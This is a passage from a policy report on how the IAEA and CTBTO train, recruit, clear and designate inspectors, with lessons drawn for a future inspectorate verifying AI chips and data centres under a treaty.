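Even the courses for inspectors could only be an introduction. The state evaluation workshop lasted four working days, while the agency took five years to reach its first overall conclusion about Japan, which had a very large nuclear programme and had declared a lot of information about it.

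### New skills and new rights

The agency already had the legal authority to use some of the new techniques, including environmental sampling inside declared facilities and some short-notice inspections. It needed the Additional Protocol to visit other places. The Board approved the model for this separate agreement in 1997, and each state can accept or refuse it.

Many states were slow to accept the Additional Protocol. GAO reported that only 69 of the 189 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had brought it into force by July 2005. The number has since risen to 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). In the other 47, inspectors who have taken the complementary access course have no right under the protocol to carry out that access.

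How much the retraining achieved is unclear. American and IAEA officials told GAO that the stronger system had helped to reveal undeclared activities in Iran, South Korea and Egypt. The agency found evidence of Egypt's activities in publications by current and former nuclear officials, so the new emphasis on open sources clearly helped there. South Korea, however, reported its own experiments while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, so the legal duty to declare probably mattered more there than inspectors' skill.

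A group of experts appointed by the IAEA's director general concluded in November 2004 that the agency's ability to detect undeclared activities remained largely untested. GAO also criticised the agency for having no way to measure that ability. Measuring it is difficult because nobody knows how many hidden programmes the inspectors have missed. In February 2010 an American official told GAO that the State Department had struggled to develop meaningful measures and was still counting things like the number of states with an Additional Protocol.

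The agency adapted a method from nuclear power plants for its own courses. Trainers list the competences a job requires, design the teaching around them and then test whether people have acquired them. The tests can show whether an inspector has learned to take a sample properly, but not whether the samples will reveal a secret plant.

### Eleven good candidates a year

Training could help only if the IAEA found enough people to train. In October 2008 the American laboratory that recruits for IAEA safeguards held a workshop on recruitment, where an IAEA official presented figures for 2005 to 2008 (Pepper, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2008, *Next Generation Safeguards Initiative Workshop on Enhanced Recruiting for International Safeguards*). About 200 people a year applied for inspector posts at grade P-3. On average, the agency invited 25 of them for interview and judged 11 well qualified. The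 number of vacancies varied, but the agency did not fill all of them in any year.

The same official expected 58 inspectors to retire over the next five years, or nearly 12 a year. Hiring every well-qualified applicant at this grade would barely have replaced them. About 170 inspectors were due to retire within ten years, so more than 22 a year would retire in the second half of that period. These calculations leave out anyone who joined at a higher grade, but also everyone who left for reasons other than retirement. The share of good applicants had been rising, however.

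Recruiting inspectors was difficult partly because nuclear companies wanted the same people and fewer students were choosing nuclear engineering. IAEA officials said the agency could find people with the right experience and knowledge of uranium enrichment or fuel reprocessing in only a few countries. Moving to Vienna also put people off, because their spouses often couldn't find work there. Staff of the American national laboratories also worried because their managers didn't always value time at the IAEA and it was hard to regain a security clearance afterwards.

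An AI inspectorate would also face a shortage of specialists, but an inspectorate for chips could at least recruit staff from ordinary data centres. Few of them would know anything about verification, but the same was true of reactor engineers.

### What GAO found, and what happened next

GAO had warned three years before the workshop that 38 of the IAEA's 75 senior inspectors and managers would retire within five years, including several inspectors who understood uranium enrichment. The IAEA generally required staff to leave at 62. It once asked the United States for a specialist in analysing environmental samples, then would not hire him because he was 62. The United States instead paid for him to work there as a part-time consultant, at a higher cost.

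The IAEA took about six months to hire somebody, and it often started recruiting only once the post was empty. A senior technician's job at its laboratory stayed vacant for more than two years. New staff then needed one to two years to become fully capable. A senior inspector who left before a successor arrived could not pass on what they knew about a particular country or process.

GAO also interviewed people who doubted that the training was good enough. A former inspector said that new colleagues lacked a good system of mentors in the field, and that some struggled to follow courses taught only in English. Officials at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which managed American support for safeguards, said that many of the best instructors were leaving, and that those who remained had less time to teach because they were also full-time inspectors with a growing workload. These are the opinions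 of a few people, but the claim about teaching time is especially plausible, since the agency was asking the same experts to do more inspections and more teaching.

In 2005 the IAEA introduced a qualification process to check that every inspector had the necessary knowledge and skills. In 2008 its safeguards department moved 32 staff to different posts to spread their knowledge, according to Pepper and colleagues. However, a formal mentoring programme was still only planned in October 2008, three years after GAO's report.

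The State Department also worked with the IAEA to convene an international panel on staffing in 2006 and 2007, which made more than 100 recommendations. A State Department official told GAO that by February 2010 there was a consensus to raise the retirement age and the IAEA was working on it. GAO's five-year forecast period was almost over by then, so the change probably came too late to keep most of the 38.

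A new AI inspectorate would have few retirements at first, but it would have a worse shortage of instructors, because nobody has ever been an AI treaty inspector. Its first instructors would have to come from other inspectorates and from data centres, and each would know only part of the job.

### The inspectorate today

The basic course has become longer. *Training the IAEA Inspectors*, a 2010 IAEA Bulletin article, follows thirteen recruits through three months of teaching, written and oral tests, and an exercise at a working nuclear power plant. One had spent 20 years as a safety engineer at Indonesia's atomic energy agency, another had worked for British Nuclear Fuels, and a third was a physicist from Mexico's nuclear regulator. The physicist said they were all speaking "the language of the safeguards inspectors" by the end.

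The IAEA's *Nuclear Safeguards Inspector (P3)* (2025), a vacancy notice reproduced by the job site Jobijoba, advertised a six-month course from March to August 2026. The ten weeks in 2001 did not include the reactor exercise or the later specialist courses, so the 2026 course may be longer partly because it combines them. The additional work since 1991 has probably also made the course longer.

Applications closed in June 2025, so a successful candidate could not finish training until more than 14 months later. An earlier IAEA notice advertised a training programme starting in February or March 2025. If the agency runs one intake a year, a candidate who misses a deadline may have to wait a year for the next.

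The entry requirements have become more flexible. Under the 2025 notice, candidates need five years of relevant experience, and experience in the nuclear field is now only a preference. Their degrees can be in information analysis or international relations as well as science or engineering, but they must also have a nuclear specialisation and some knowledge of the fuel cycle. Inspectors still audit records, service cameras and take samples, but their duties have widened to include joining the groups that evaluate whole countries, and they can become the officer responsible for a country.

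The department as a whole has grown much faster than the number of inspectors.

| Year | Safeguards staff | Inspectors | Inspectors as a share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 7 | 0 | 0% |
| 1970 | 70 | 40 | 57% |
| 1980 | 270 | 120 | 44% |
| 1986 | About 440 | 190 | 43% |
| 2000 | Just over 600 | 213 | About 35% |
| Latest count | About 870 | About 275 | About 32% |

The last row comes from an undated IAEA publication and counts only inspectors whom the agency regularly sends into the field. Since 1986 the department has gained about 430 people, of whom only about 85 are inspectors by this count. The others include analysts, laboratory staff, software specialists and equipment technicians. Pepper and colleagues cite an IAEA forecast that work at headquarters would grow by 50% by 2030 and fieldwork by only 10% to 25%.

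Counts of inspectors vary because definitions differ. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* gives the number as 350. Pepper and colleagues report that the department had 444 professional staff and that 90% of them were designated inspectors, or about 400 people in 2008. Yet the IAEA counted 250 inspectors in 2010. Evidently, many people are authorized to inspect but mostly do other work. For example, an engineer who looks after monitoring equipment may also act as an inspector if the Board approves, according to the IAEA's *Instrumentation Engineer(P3)*.

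Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Divided among 275 people, that is about 51 days each. They spend the rest of the year on travel, preparation, reports and evaluation, so someone lent by an AI institute to an inspectorate would spend most of their time on these tasks.

### Help from member states

The IAEA has never relied entirely on its own staff. Under member-state support programmes, governments pay for experts, equipment and research that the agency can't afford or doesn't have. Grumm recalls that instruments on the market proved inadequate in the late 1970s and that several states helped to develop better ones.

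Such help can also improve the agency's analysis. Experts from 13 states and the European Commission recently helped it define a model secret nuclear plant, including standard times for processing enough material for a weapon. IAEA staff use this model to estimate how quickly a particular state could get that material by different routes, and they check the fastest and most sensitive routes most often. An AI inspectorate would want similar estimates of how long a state would need to complete a large training run in secret. AI institute staff could help estimate the computing time, and data-centre engineers could help estimate the construction time.

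The best-known form of help is the loan of cost-free experts. The United States also pays for junior professional officers, recent graduates who spend one or two years at the agency. By late 2008 it had funded ten of these assignments, in areas such as satellite imagery, open-source research, software and equipment. The agency struggled to recruit people with most of these skills after 1991. A government can lend a specialist without waiting for the agency's budget to grow.

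Voluntary support from member states can make an inspectorate dependent on one country. GAO estimated that American agencies provided $27.2 million of technical support in 2004, and the United States supplied an average of 83% of all voluntary cash contributions for safeguards between 1998 and 2004. If an AI inspectorate received most of its experts from the United States, China would have reason to question its neutrality.

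The agency also tries to widen its pool of candidates. Since 1983 it has run a traineeship for young graduates and junior professionals, particularly from countries with little or no nuclear industry, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards training*. The ten-month programme prepares them to work for the IAEA or for a safeguards authority at home. The IAEA (2026) offers up to nine places for 2027, with a stipend totalling about €21,000 at current rates. A similar scheme would give an AI inspectorate at least a few candidates from countries without large AI companies, though nine trainees a year would be too few to fill an inspectorate of 275, the size of the IAEA's, and some would return to jobs at home.

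Some training has to take place where the equipment is. In December 2025 ABACC, Brazil and Argentina's joint nuclear inspection agency, held a five-day course on Brazil's uranium enrichment plants for six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA. They started in a laboratory in Rio de Janeiro and then went to an enrichment plant in Resende. Speakers came from the IAEA, the Brazilian navy's technology centre and elsewhere, so some of the people who know the technology best helped train those who check it. But a host can leave out whatever it doesn't want inspectors to notice, so inspectors also need independent teachers.

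### Waiting for the laboratory

The IAEA also got outside help from laboratories, and in 2005 this was the slowest kind. It sent environmental samples to a network of laboratories in eight countries, and a US Air Force laboratory analysed most of them. The average sample took two to three months. Even an urgent one took at least three weeks, and some took six months.

The network had too much work because inspectors were investigating Iran and Libya. The two countries added about 100 samples between 2003 and 2004. This was a moderate increase, given that the agency took 590 samples at nuclear facilities in 2004, but it was enough to delay results that inspectors needed quickly. Spare capacity would have cost more in quiet years, which may be why the network had none.

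An AI inspectorate would need laboratories to examine suspicious chips. If it used member states' laboratories, a single large investigation could cause the same sort of delay. If a laboratory took six months to report, a forbidden training run might be over by then. The inspectorate could do simple tests itself on site and ask the laboratories to reserve some capacity for urgent cases.

The IAEA also does some of its laboratory work on site, and its job advert *Safeguards Inspector (Radioanalyst)(P3)* is for an inspector who prepares and measures nuclear samples there. This specialist job may be a better model for AI evaluators than the general inspector's job. An evaluator could rerun declared workloads or test a model while engineers checked the building.

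### Skills without access

The main difference between the IAEA in 1991 and an AI institute today is that the IAEA already had an inspectorate with legal access to nuclear facilities. Its staff had been visiting them for almost thirty years. They knew how to deal with a host, protect a sample and write a report that a government might dispute. The new courses added to this experience, and the agency could send people straight from the classroom to a real facility.

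AI institutes have much of the technical knowledge but no comparable access, since even the European AI Office has powers only over companies. A course could teach evaluation researchers about seals, sampling and rack maps, but they would have nowhere to practise under treaty conditions unless a data-centre operator volunteered.

The IAEA's history therefore suggests that retraining can work for people who already understand the facilities and how to inspect them. It is weaker evidence that a government could turn model testers into inspectors by sending them on a course, because they would also need to learn what the IAEA's recruits already knew before they trained in Vienna.

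Inspectors may also be unable to use their legal right of access. After military attacks on Iran in June 2025, the IAEA withdrew all its inspectors from the country for safety reasons (IAEA, 2025). In January 2026 it warned Iran that without declarations and access, the agency could not conclude that nuclear material had stayed in peaceful use (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. The agency still had skilled inspectors but could not use them at the affected sites.

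The AI institutes may most closely resemble the IAEA of 1959, when seven people had no agreements to enforce and worked on methods instead. Institute staff could already use the Training Section's approach to list the competences an AI inspector would need, and write a first course with data-centre engineers and former nuclear inspectors. Running the course once at a commercial data centre would show which parts evaluation researchers can learn in ten weeks.

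## How the CTBTO trains inspectors for a treaty not yet in force

The CTBTO has been training inspectors since 1997 but has never carried out a real inspection, because its treaty takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them have not, according to *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (Gungor, 2026). The number was eight in 2015 and rose when Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Anyone who set up an AI inspectorate would also begin by training people for a job that doesn't yet exist.

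### A roster instead of permanent inspectors

Unlike the IAEA and the OPCW, which employ their inspectors permanently, the CTBTO relies on a roster of trained people who keep other jobs until the secretariat calls them up for an inspection. Mackby (2015), in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*, explains that the CTBTO uses a roster because inspections are unlikely to happen often. Sensors do the routine monitoring, and an inspection takes place only if a state asks for one and the treaty's Executive Council agrees, so a permanent team might wait years for its first assignment.

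States nominate the candidates. In 2016 the secretariat wanted experts in fields such as radiation measurement, environmental sampling and seismology who had perfect English and were willing to work in remote places, according to CTBTO's *Training the third generation of on-site inspectors*. The secretariat trains the candidates and adds those who finish to the roster. Until the treaty is in force, they are surrogate inspectors, who inspect only in exercises. The roster has about 170 people, including some of the secretariat's own staff, according to CTBTO's *On-Site Inspection Training*. Inspectors stay on the roster as long as their government designates them, they refresh their skills and they remain physically fit.

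This arrangement keeps specialists in practice, because a geophysicist who surveys rock all year probably stays sharper than one who waits in Vienna for a call. But employers have to release people with almost no warning, since the Executive Council has 96 hours to decide on a request and the inspectors must reach the country within six days.

In 2012 the CTBTO held two build-up exercises, which rehearse parts of an inspection before a full-scale exercise. They showed how much office work a roster of inspectors involves. Sweeney (2013), in *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-20*, records that staff wanted to update the inspectors' contact details constantly, collect visa information in advance and have contracts ready before any request. The full team couldn't arrive in the first few hours, so a core group from the secretariat would start planning without it. Some of that group would then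 go into the field, so even an inspectorate with a roster needs some permanent staff who can inspect.

The exercises have hardly tested whether enough inspectors would come. In 2012 the organisers simulated most of the call-up and travel, and planned to leave out the full launch phase again in 2013 and 2014. The secretariat arranged visas and flights for the 2014 exercise, but preparations had taken four years, according to IPS's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014), so the inspectors presumably knew the dates well in advance.

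The roster's total of 170 people is a poor guide to readiness without a count for each speciality, because a team of 40, the number of inspectors in recent exercises, needs the right mixture of skills. Suppose the roster had ten specialities with 17 people in each, and the team needed four from each. If each person independently had a 50% chance of being free, the secretariat could fill all ten specialities about 94% of the time. At 30%, about 51 people would still be free on average, more than the team needs, but the secretariat could fill every speciality only about 10% of the time. The real roster isn't divided so neatly, and some people have more than one skill.

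An AI treaty could use a roster for challenge inspections of suspected sites, which should be fairly rare in any one country. AI institutes could then contribute evaluators without losing them permanently. A roster would be much less suitable for declared sites, where staff have to maintain the sensors and check the readings every week.

### The course sequence

The secretariat began in early 1997 by investigating what inspectors would need to know. It then trained people in cycles, each taking one group from the first course to the last. The first two cycles produced more than 100 surrogate inspectors. The third, which had 50 places, began in 2016 and was meant to last about three and a half years, but it didn't end until 2021.

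The present linear programme follows the model of the third cycle but lets newcomers join partway through, after a regional introductory course that the CTBTO holds every two years. It also includes refresher training. CTBTO's *Surrogate Inspector Trainees Gain Valuable Insights with new OSI Training Programme* sets out the sequence as it stood in late 2023:

1. The introductory course covers the treaty's rules, navigation, communications, environmental sampling and radiation monitoring. Trainees practise negotiating over managed access and finish with a short field mission.
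2. The health, safety and security course covers radiation, first aid, helicopter flights, convoys and mines. Trainees take samples in a simulated contaminated area and keep the chain of custody for them.
3. A course on supporting operations in the field comes next.
4. The last common course deals with visual observation and with techniques for finding radioactive traces.
5. Trainees then specialise according to their expertise and their role in the inspection team.

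The first two courses took six days each. The introductory course had 36 trainees and the second had 77, from 37 states. Many of the trainees in the second course who weren't in the first had probably taken a regional introductory course instead.

A six-day course is too short to teach someone seismology, so the CTBTO leaves that to universities and employers and teaches seismologists how to inspect. Its shared courses also teach each specialist enough about the others' work to be useful on the same team. An AI inspectorate could do the same with a first course in which evaluators and electrical engineers practised together, copying logs and negotiating access to a locked room. They would then train separately, evaluators in judging reruns of declared workloads and engineers in judging power readings.

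Team leaders need further training. In June 2025, thirteen trainees from ten states spent four days in Vienna on report writing and negotiation, according to CTBTO's *Strengthening On-site Inspection Leadership*. They drafted the document that sets out a team's preliminary findings, then argued with people playing the host government about where the team could put its base.

The CTBTO's head of training, Ron Gavish, told the 2012 workshop that adequate preparation for an exercise required finished or nearly finished procedures, the actual equipment and the names of the participants. An AI inspectorate could already meet these conditions for counting chips or copying logs, but not for taps between AI chips, because suitable hardware doesn't exist.

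### Testing the inspectors

The CTBTO has held three full-scale exercises, with smaller ones in between.

| Exercise | Scale | What reviewers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 2008 | First full-scale exercise | Many parts of the system still needed work |
| Two build-up exercises, 2012 | More than 90 participants in the second | Better logistics, but weaknesses in health and safety and in equipment checks |
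| Jordan, 2014 | 40 inspectors among about 200 participants | Clear improvement on 2008, but slow data handling |
| Hungary, 2024 | 40 surrogate inspectors among more than 130 participants | Gaps in techniques and procedures, without public details |
| Namibia, 2026 | About 250 participants | No findings yet, as the exercise was due to end on 20 November |

The Jordan exercise has the fullest public account. In its scenario, the invented country of Alluvia accused its neighbour Maridia of a secret nuclear test. The inspectors had 30 days to search 1,000 square kilometres near the Dead Sea, and they used 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty allows. They began with flights, satellite images and ground visits, marked 29 areas of interest, and soon concentrated on two. They found xenon and argon in soil gas at an old quarry, which an expert told Mackby could be strong evidence of a nuclear explosion.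 Maridia blamed an earthquake and a medical isotope plant.

The team's hardest moment came when an inspector was wiping a pipe for a sample and its cap came off in his hand. He should have asked permission before touching it. Maridia's representative demanded an explanation, suggested that the inspector might have to leave and threatened to keep the team away from the site if it happened again. At the time, the team needed Maridia's permission to bring in large drilling machines, which Maridia managed to delay for a few days. An AI evaluator could easily make a similar mistake, for example by typing a command on the host's server to see what it does. That is good practice in an institute's own laboratory, but during an inspection it could give the host a reason to stop the visit.

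Most of the published judgements come from people involved in the exercise. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, claimed it had shown that hiding a nuclear explosion was "absolutely hopeless". John Walker, who led the evaluation team, was more careful. His preliminary assessment called the exercise successful "on its own terms" and noted improvements since 2008. Peter Sankey, who helped write the scenario, said the team needed to upload and process information faster. This problem may have persisted, as a paper from the CTBTO's 2025 research fellowship recommends better data integration for the next exercise, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*.

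Evaluators also need a fixed standard, because without one they can show that a team has improved but not that it is good enough. Two years before the CTBTO's exercise in Jordan, its evaluators had chosen four broad questions, about progress, preparedness, gaps in capability and training, and the usefulness of the exercises themselves. They were still looking for definitions of words like "timely" and "effective".

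In some ways the exercise was harder than a real inspection. The organisers compressed the first phase from 25 days to 10, and the teams worked 12 to 14 hours a day. In other ways it was easier, because Maridia had fewer staff than a real host would and the scenario included an explosion to find. An exercise with no explosion would show how often inspectors suspect an innocent state.

The next full-scale exercise came twelve years later. In 2024 the CTBTO rehearsed for it in Hungary and still expected to hold it in 2025 (CTBTO, 2024). Afterwards 76 experts from 41 states spent five days discussing what had gone wrong in that rehearsal and earlier ones. CTBTO's *Lessons learned to action* mentions gaps in inspection techniques and procedures but doesn't identify them. In July 2025 the organization expected to hold the exercise in Sri Lanka, according to New Era's *Floyd reappointed as CTBTO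 executive secretary*, but in November it announced Namibia instead. Anyone who joined the third training cycle in 2016 therefore waited ten years for a chance to take part in a full-scale exercise.

The Namibia exercise began in October 2026. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's present head, said in Chernenko's interview *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* that the participants came from more than 60 countries, including Russia. Some of them play the inspectors, some the inspected state and some the state that asked for the inspection. If the team again has 40 inspectors, about 210 of the 250 participants have other roles. Attendance alone can't prove whether the CTBTO can carry out an inspection when it has to, though Africanews reports that the exercise will. Even a good evaluation would cover only one team in one desert. CTBTO (2025) promised external evaluators,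 so there may eventually be better evidence, such as how long each step took and which mistakes the inspectors made.

### The analysts who already have a job

The CTBTO's data analysts work with real monitoring data every day. By late 2025 the organization had certified 307 of its 337 planned monitoring facilities, which send their measurements to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software processes the data first, and analysts check the results. A CTBTO vacancy notice for a lead analyst lists a degree in geophysics among the qualifications. The lead analyst locates events from waves in the ground, sea and air, reviews the work of more junior analysts, gives them feedback and trains newcomers. According to another notice, analysts of radioactive particles and gases also help train new colleagues.

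Analysts get far more practice than inspectors. A prototype of the CTBTO's data centre, which ran from January 1995 to February 2000, listed 99,212 events, or about 53 a day. The great majority of such events are natural earthquakes, so analysts become very good at recognising ordinary signals. They seldom see a nuclear test, since there have been fewer than a dozen since 1996. Analysts monitoring AI data centres under a treaty would be in a similar position, with thousands of ordinary computing jobs to learn from and perhaps no confirmed violations.

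The CTBTO also trains analysts who work for their own governments. A basic course in March 2026 lasted three weeks, according to CTBTO's *Training Course on NDC Capacity Building*. People who complete it can apply for a three-week advanced course, with one week online and two in Vienna, according to CTBTO's *NDC Waveform Advanced Analyst Course including SeisComP (Hybrid Format)*. Governments need these analysts because the treaty lets only states judge whether an explosion was nuclear, and a state without its own analysts has to trust someone else's interpretation.

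AI institutes might be better suited to this national role than to inspecting. If an inspectorate sent its readings to every party, an institute could interpret them for its own government. The institute would need to hire some electrical and network engineers, but its machine-learning researchers would be useful from the start.

Preparing for a treaty is expensive. The CTBTO's 2025 budget was $139 million, and the organization has spent around 80% of its funds since 1997 on verification, according to CTBTO (2025). That share is about $2.5 billion. Governments probably find the expense easier to justify because they already benefit from the CTBTO's sensors, which also support tsunami warnings and earthquake research. An AI inspectorate with no treaty to enforce would find it harder to point to similar benefits.

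### The scientists who came before the treaty

The data analysts also had a head start on the inspectors, because scientists had begun to design the monitoring system two decades before the treaty. In July 1973 seismologists met in Geneva to discuss how to detect underground tests. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) reports that two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would not lead to anything concrete. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and on 22 July 1976 the multilateral disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to specify an international system for detecting and identifying seismic events.

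The early sessions included experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, both German states, India and Pakistan, among others. A Chinese expert had joined by 1986. At first, analysts in each country read the arrival times and strengths of seismic waves by eye and sent them to the others by telex in a standard format. The group then ran three large tests, mostly using natural earthquakes.

| Test | What the participants exchanged | Where they analysed it |
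|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Brief measurements of each signal | Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1991 | The same measurements and full recordings | The same four cities |
| 1995 to 2000 | Data in real time, eventually from more than 200 facilities | One prototype centre in Arlington |

Scientists from many countries came to Arlington to help run the prototype in the third test, and several of the analysts and engineers trained there later supported the centre in Vienna. The group held its last meeting in August 1996, and many of its members moved to the CTBTO's secretariat or joined national delegations. Frode Ringdal, a Norwegian seismologist, was the group's scientific secretary for all twenty years and then worked in the CTBTO's verification working group until 2016, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit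 and Kværna.

VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) credits the group with keeping the idea of a test ban alive when few governments wanted one. VERTIC, a London verification organisation, was exploring a similar group for nuclear disarmament at the time, and Console was a member of the original group, so neither is a neutral judge. The tests and the later careers are well documented, but it is much harder to know whether the group brought the treaty any closer, because governments negotiated it only after the Cold War had ended.

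The data centre started with tested software and trained analysts, but inspectors got no comparable preparation because the group's task was to design a monitoring system. This may be one reason the CTBTO's inspection staff still lacked important expertise in 2008.

### What the AI institutes' network lacks

The ten-member network of AI institutes resembles the seismologists in some ways. Its members are government bodies that work on technical methods before any treaty exists. Their joint guidance on keeping test results comparable is a little like the seismologists' standard format for reporting earthquakes.

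The differences are larger. The Soviet Union and the United States both took part in the seismologists' group, while China is outside the AI network. The seismologists also had a mandate to specify a monitoring system, which the AI institutes lack, and reported to a body that could negotiate a treaty. According to VERTIC, Dahlman thought this formal link allowed governments to commit experts and invest in monitoring stations and tests. Seismology was also the science a test ban needed, whereas a treaty limiting chips would depend mostly on skills that evaluators don't have.

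The network could still copy the group's method of testing a system on harmless events. One member could rent a few hundred chips, run a secret list of ordinary computing jobs for a month, and record the power and network readings. Analysts in the other countries would try to reconstruct the list from those readings. The test would produce error rates, and the institutes would quickly learn which engineers they needed to hire.

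Chinese participation would make such a test much more valuable, because China is unlikely to accept error rates that ten other governments had measured without it. It would also be more sensitive than exchanging seismograms, which contain few secrets, because readings from a working data centre could reveal how a company trains its models. Running invented jobs on rented chips would avoid most of that risk, so both sides could take part before they had agreed on anything else.

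## Security clearances, nationality and the inspected state's consent

Training alone won't get an inspector into a data centre. Under an AI treaty, one person might need four separate permissions.

| Permission | Who grants it | What it opens | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | A national government | That government's classified information, as far as the job requires it | The same government |
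| Confidentiality undertaking, a promise to keep secrets learned at work | The inspectorate accepts it when it hires the inspector | The declarations, readings and reports the inspector needs | The inspectorate, by removing access or dismissing the inspector |
| Designation | The inspectorate's head, once the inspected state has agreed | Inspections in that state | The head, including at the state's request |
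| Agreement to show trade secrets | The company, unless the law obliges it | The code, logs or models named in the agreement | The company, within the terms of the contract |

Even the highest British security clearance gives an evaluator no right to enter a Chinese data centre. China would have to accept the evaluator as an inspector, and that acceptance would not give access to British intelligence reports. AI institutes are most used to getting permission from companies, which invite them to test models. A state that joined a treaty could require its companies by law to admit inspectors, and a company that disliked a particular inspector would then have to ask its government to object.

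### Clearance rules in Britain and the United States

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, but some posts require security vetting. According to AISI's *Careers*, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, the most thorough of the three, usually requires at least ten. A researcher who moved to London when the institute opened in November 2023 would normally have to wait until late 2033 for Developed Vetting.

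Peter Wallich told GovInsider that clearances can keep experts without a long history in the UK out of classified settings. Under a treaty, an evaluator who had recently arrived in the UK could help rerun a declared workload but might not be able to read the intelligence that prompted the visit. The same person might be easier to place in an international inspectorate, because a Brazilian with no British clearance, for example, has weaker ties to the British state.

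American safeguards specialists have often held security clearances, and in 2008 Pepper and colleagues reported that most successful candidates who held one had to give it up to join the IAEA. Postings usually lasted two to seven years, and regaining a clearance could take another one to two. Some people decided not to apply, and others turned down job offers. Some laboratories could put a clearance on standby, and a bill then before the Senate included a provision to keep clearances active for Americans at the IAEA. These findings are old and come from a workshop of 44 people, so they show that the problem existed but not how common it is today.

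### Why a clearance can count against an inspector

Keeping clearances active would probably help the United States recruit, but it could make American inspectors less welcome elsewhere. A clearance is evidence to the inspected state that another government has investigated the inspector and trusts them with its secrets. The holder usually has continuing duties to that government, which may include reporting contacts with foreigners. The government can also end a career in classified work by withdrawing the clearance, which gives it some influence over an inspector who plans to return home. None of this proves that the inspector is a spy, but Chinese officials could reasonably be as wary of a cleared American as American officials would be of an engineer vetted by China's security services.

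International inspectorates try to limit governments' influence on inspectors through their staff rules. The IAEA and the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which inspected Iraq in 2002 and 2003, forbade their staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, as UNMOVIC told the Security Council. Inspectors can keep old secrets without breaking this rule, but reporting to their home government about people they met during an inspection would be much harder to reconcile with it.

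An inspector's nationality can also cause difficulties even when no clearance is required. The IAEA spreads its posts among its member states, and Pepper and colleagues found that its secretariat regarded 12% as a fair share for the United States, which paid 25% of the regular budget. When Americans held more than that share, American candidates could be at a disadvantage, and an American was less likely to get a job in a unit that already had an American. If an AI inspectorate had 50 posts for machine-learning specialists and applied a strict 12% limit, it could hire six Americans and would have to fill the other 44 posts from other countries. That would make the inspectorate look more neutral, but much of the experience of training frontier models is in American companies.

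### Keeping the host's secrets

The IAEA's model agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person except the Board of Governors and staff who need the information for safeguards work, and even they may receive only what is necessary. It may publish summaries if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. A state can also ask inspectors to study especially sensitive design information on its own premises, so that no copy goes to Vienna.

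The Additional Protocol, which widens inspectors' access, also requires the agency to maintain a strict system for protecting confidential information, including secrecy terms in employment conditions and procedures for dealing with breaches, according to the US State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). An AI inspectorate could copy most of this. It would also need rules about what inspectors may remember and use later, since someone who has seen how a company trains its models can leave knowing the main idea without taking a document.

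If an inspector breaks the promise, the host has few remedies. An international body can dismiss its staff but can't imprison them. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* would give inspectors the inviolability of diplomats, so the host could not arrest them, and they would keep their immunity afterwards for official acts. These protections shield honest inspectors from a government that dislikes their findings, but they also help explain why governments want to decide in advance who may come.

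### Accepting and refusing an inspector

Under the IAEA's model agreement, designation works as follows:

1. The director general sends the state the official's name, qualifications, nationality and grade.
2. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts.
3. If it accepts, the director general may designate the official as an inspector for that state.
4. If it objects, at this stage or at any later time, the agency must propose somebody else.
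5. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board for "appropriate action".

The IAEA had much the same procedure in its 1961 rules for inspectors. The state doesn't have to give a reason for rejecting an inspector, and under the model agreement it can delay a designation by not replying. The Additional Protocol prevents this delay. According to the State Department's analysis, an inspector counts as designated unless the state rejects them within three months of learning that the Board has approved them. The United States kept its right to withdraw its acceptance of an inspector later.

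Iran used this right in September 2023, when it withdrew the designations of several inspectors. Grossi wrote in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023) that they made up about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country. They had worked at Iran's enrichment plants and had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology". Grossi condemned the decision but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. Iran's foreign ministry called the decision retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Two months later Grossi was still calling the loss a "very serious blow", according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

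The agency could propose replacements, but few people know enrichment well. Suppose an AI inspectorate had twelve inspectors designated for a country, and only three of them could recognise a counterfeit chip. If the state refused those three, the inspectorate would keep 75% of its team but have nobody who could identify counterfeits. The state could still claim to be accepting inspections, since the other nine inspectors could count serial numbers.

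An AI treaty could limit a state's power to refuse inspectors by requiring each state to keep a minimum number of accepted inspectors in every speciality. A state that refused a chip examiner would have to accept another before the refusal took effect. The treaty could also bar objections after the inspectorate announced a visit. Removing the right to refuse would probably go too far, because a state may occasionally have good evidence that an inspector works for somebody else.

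### How UNSCOM lost its reputation for independence

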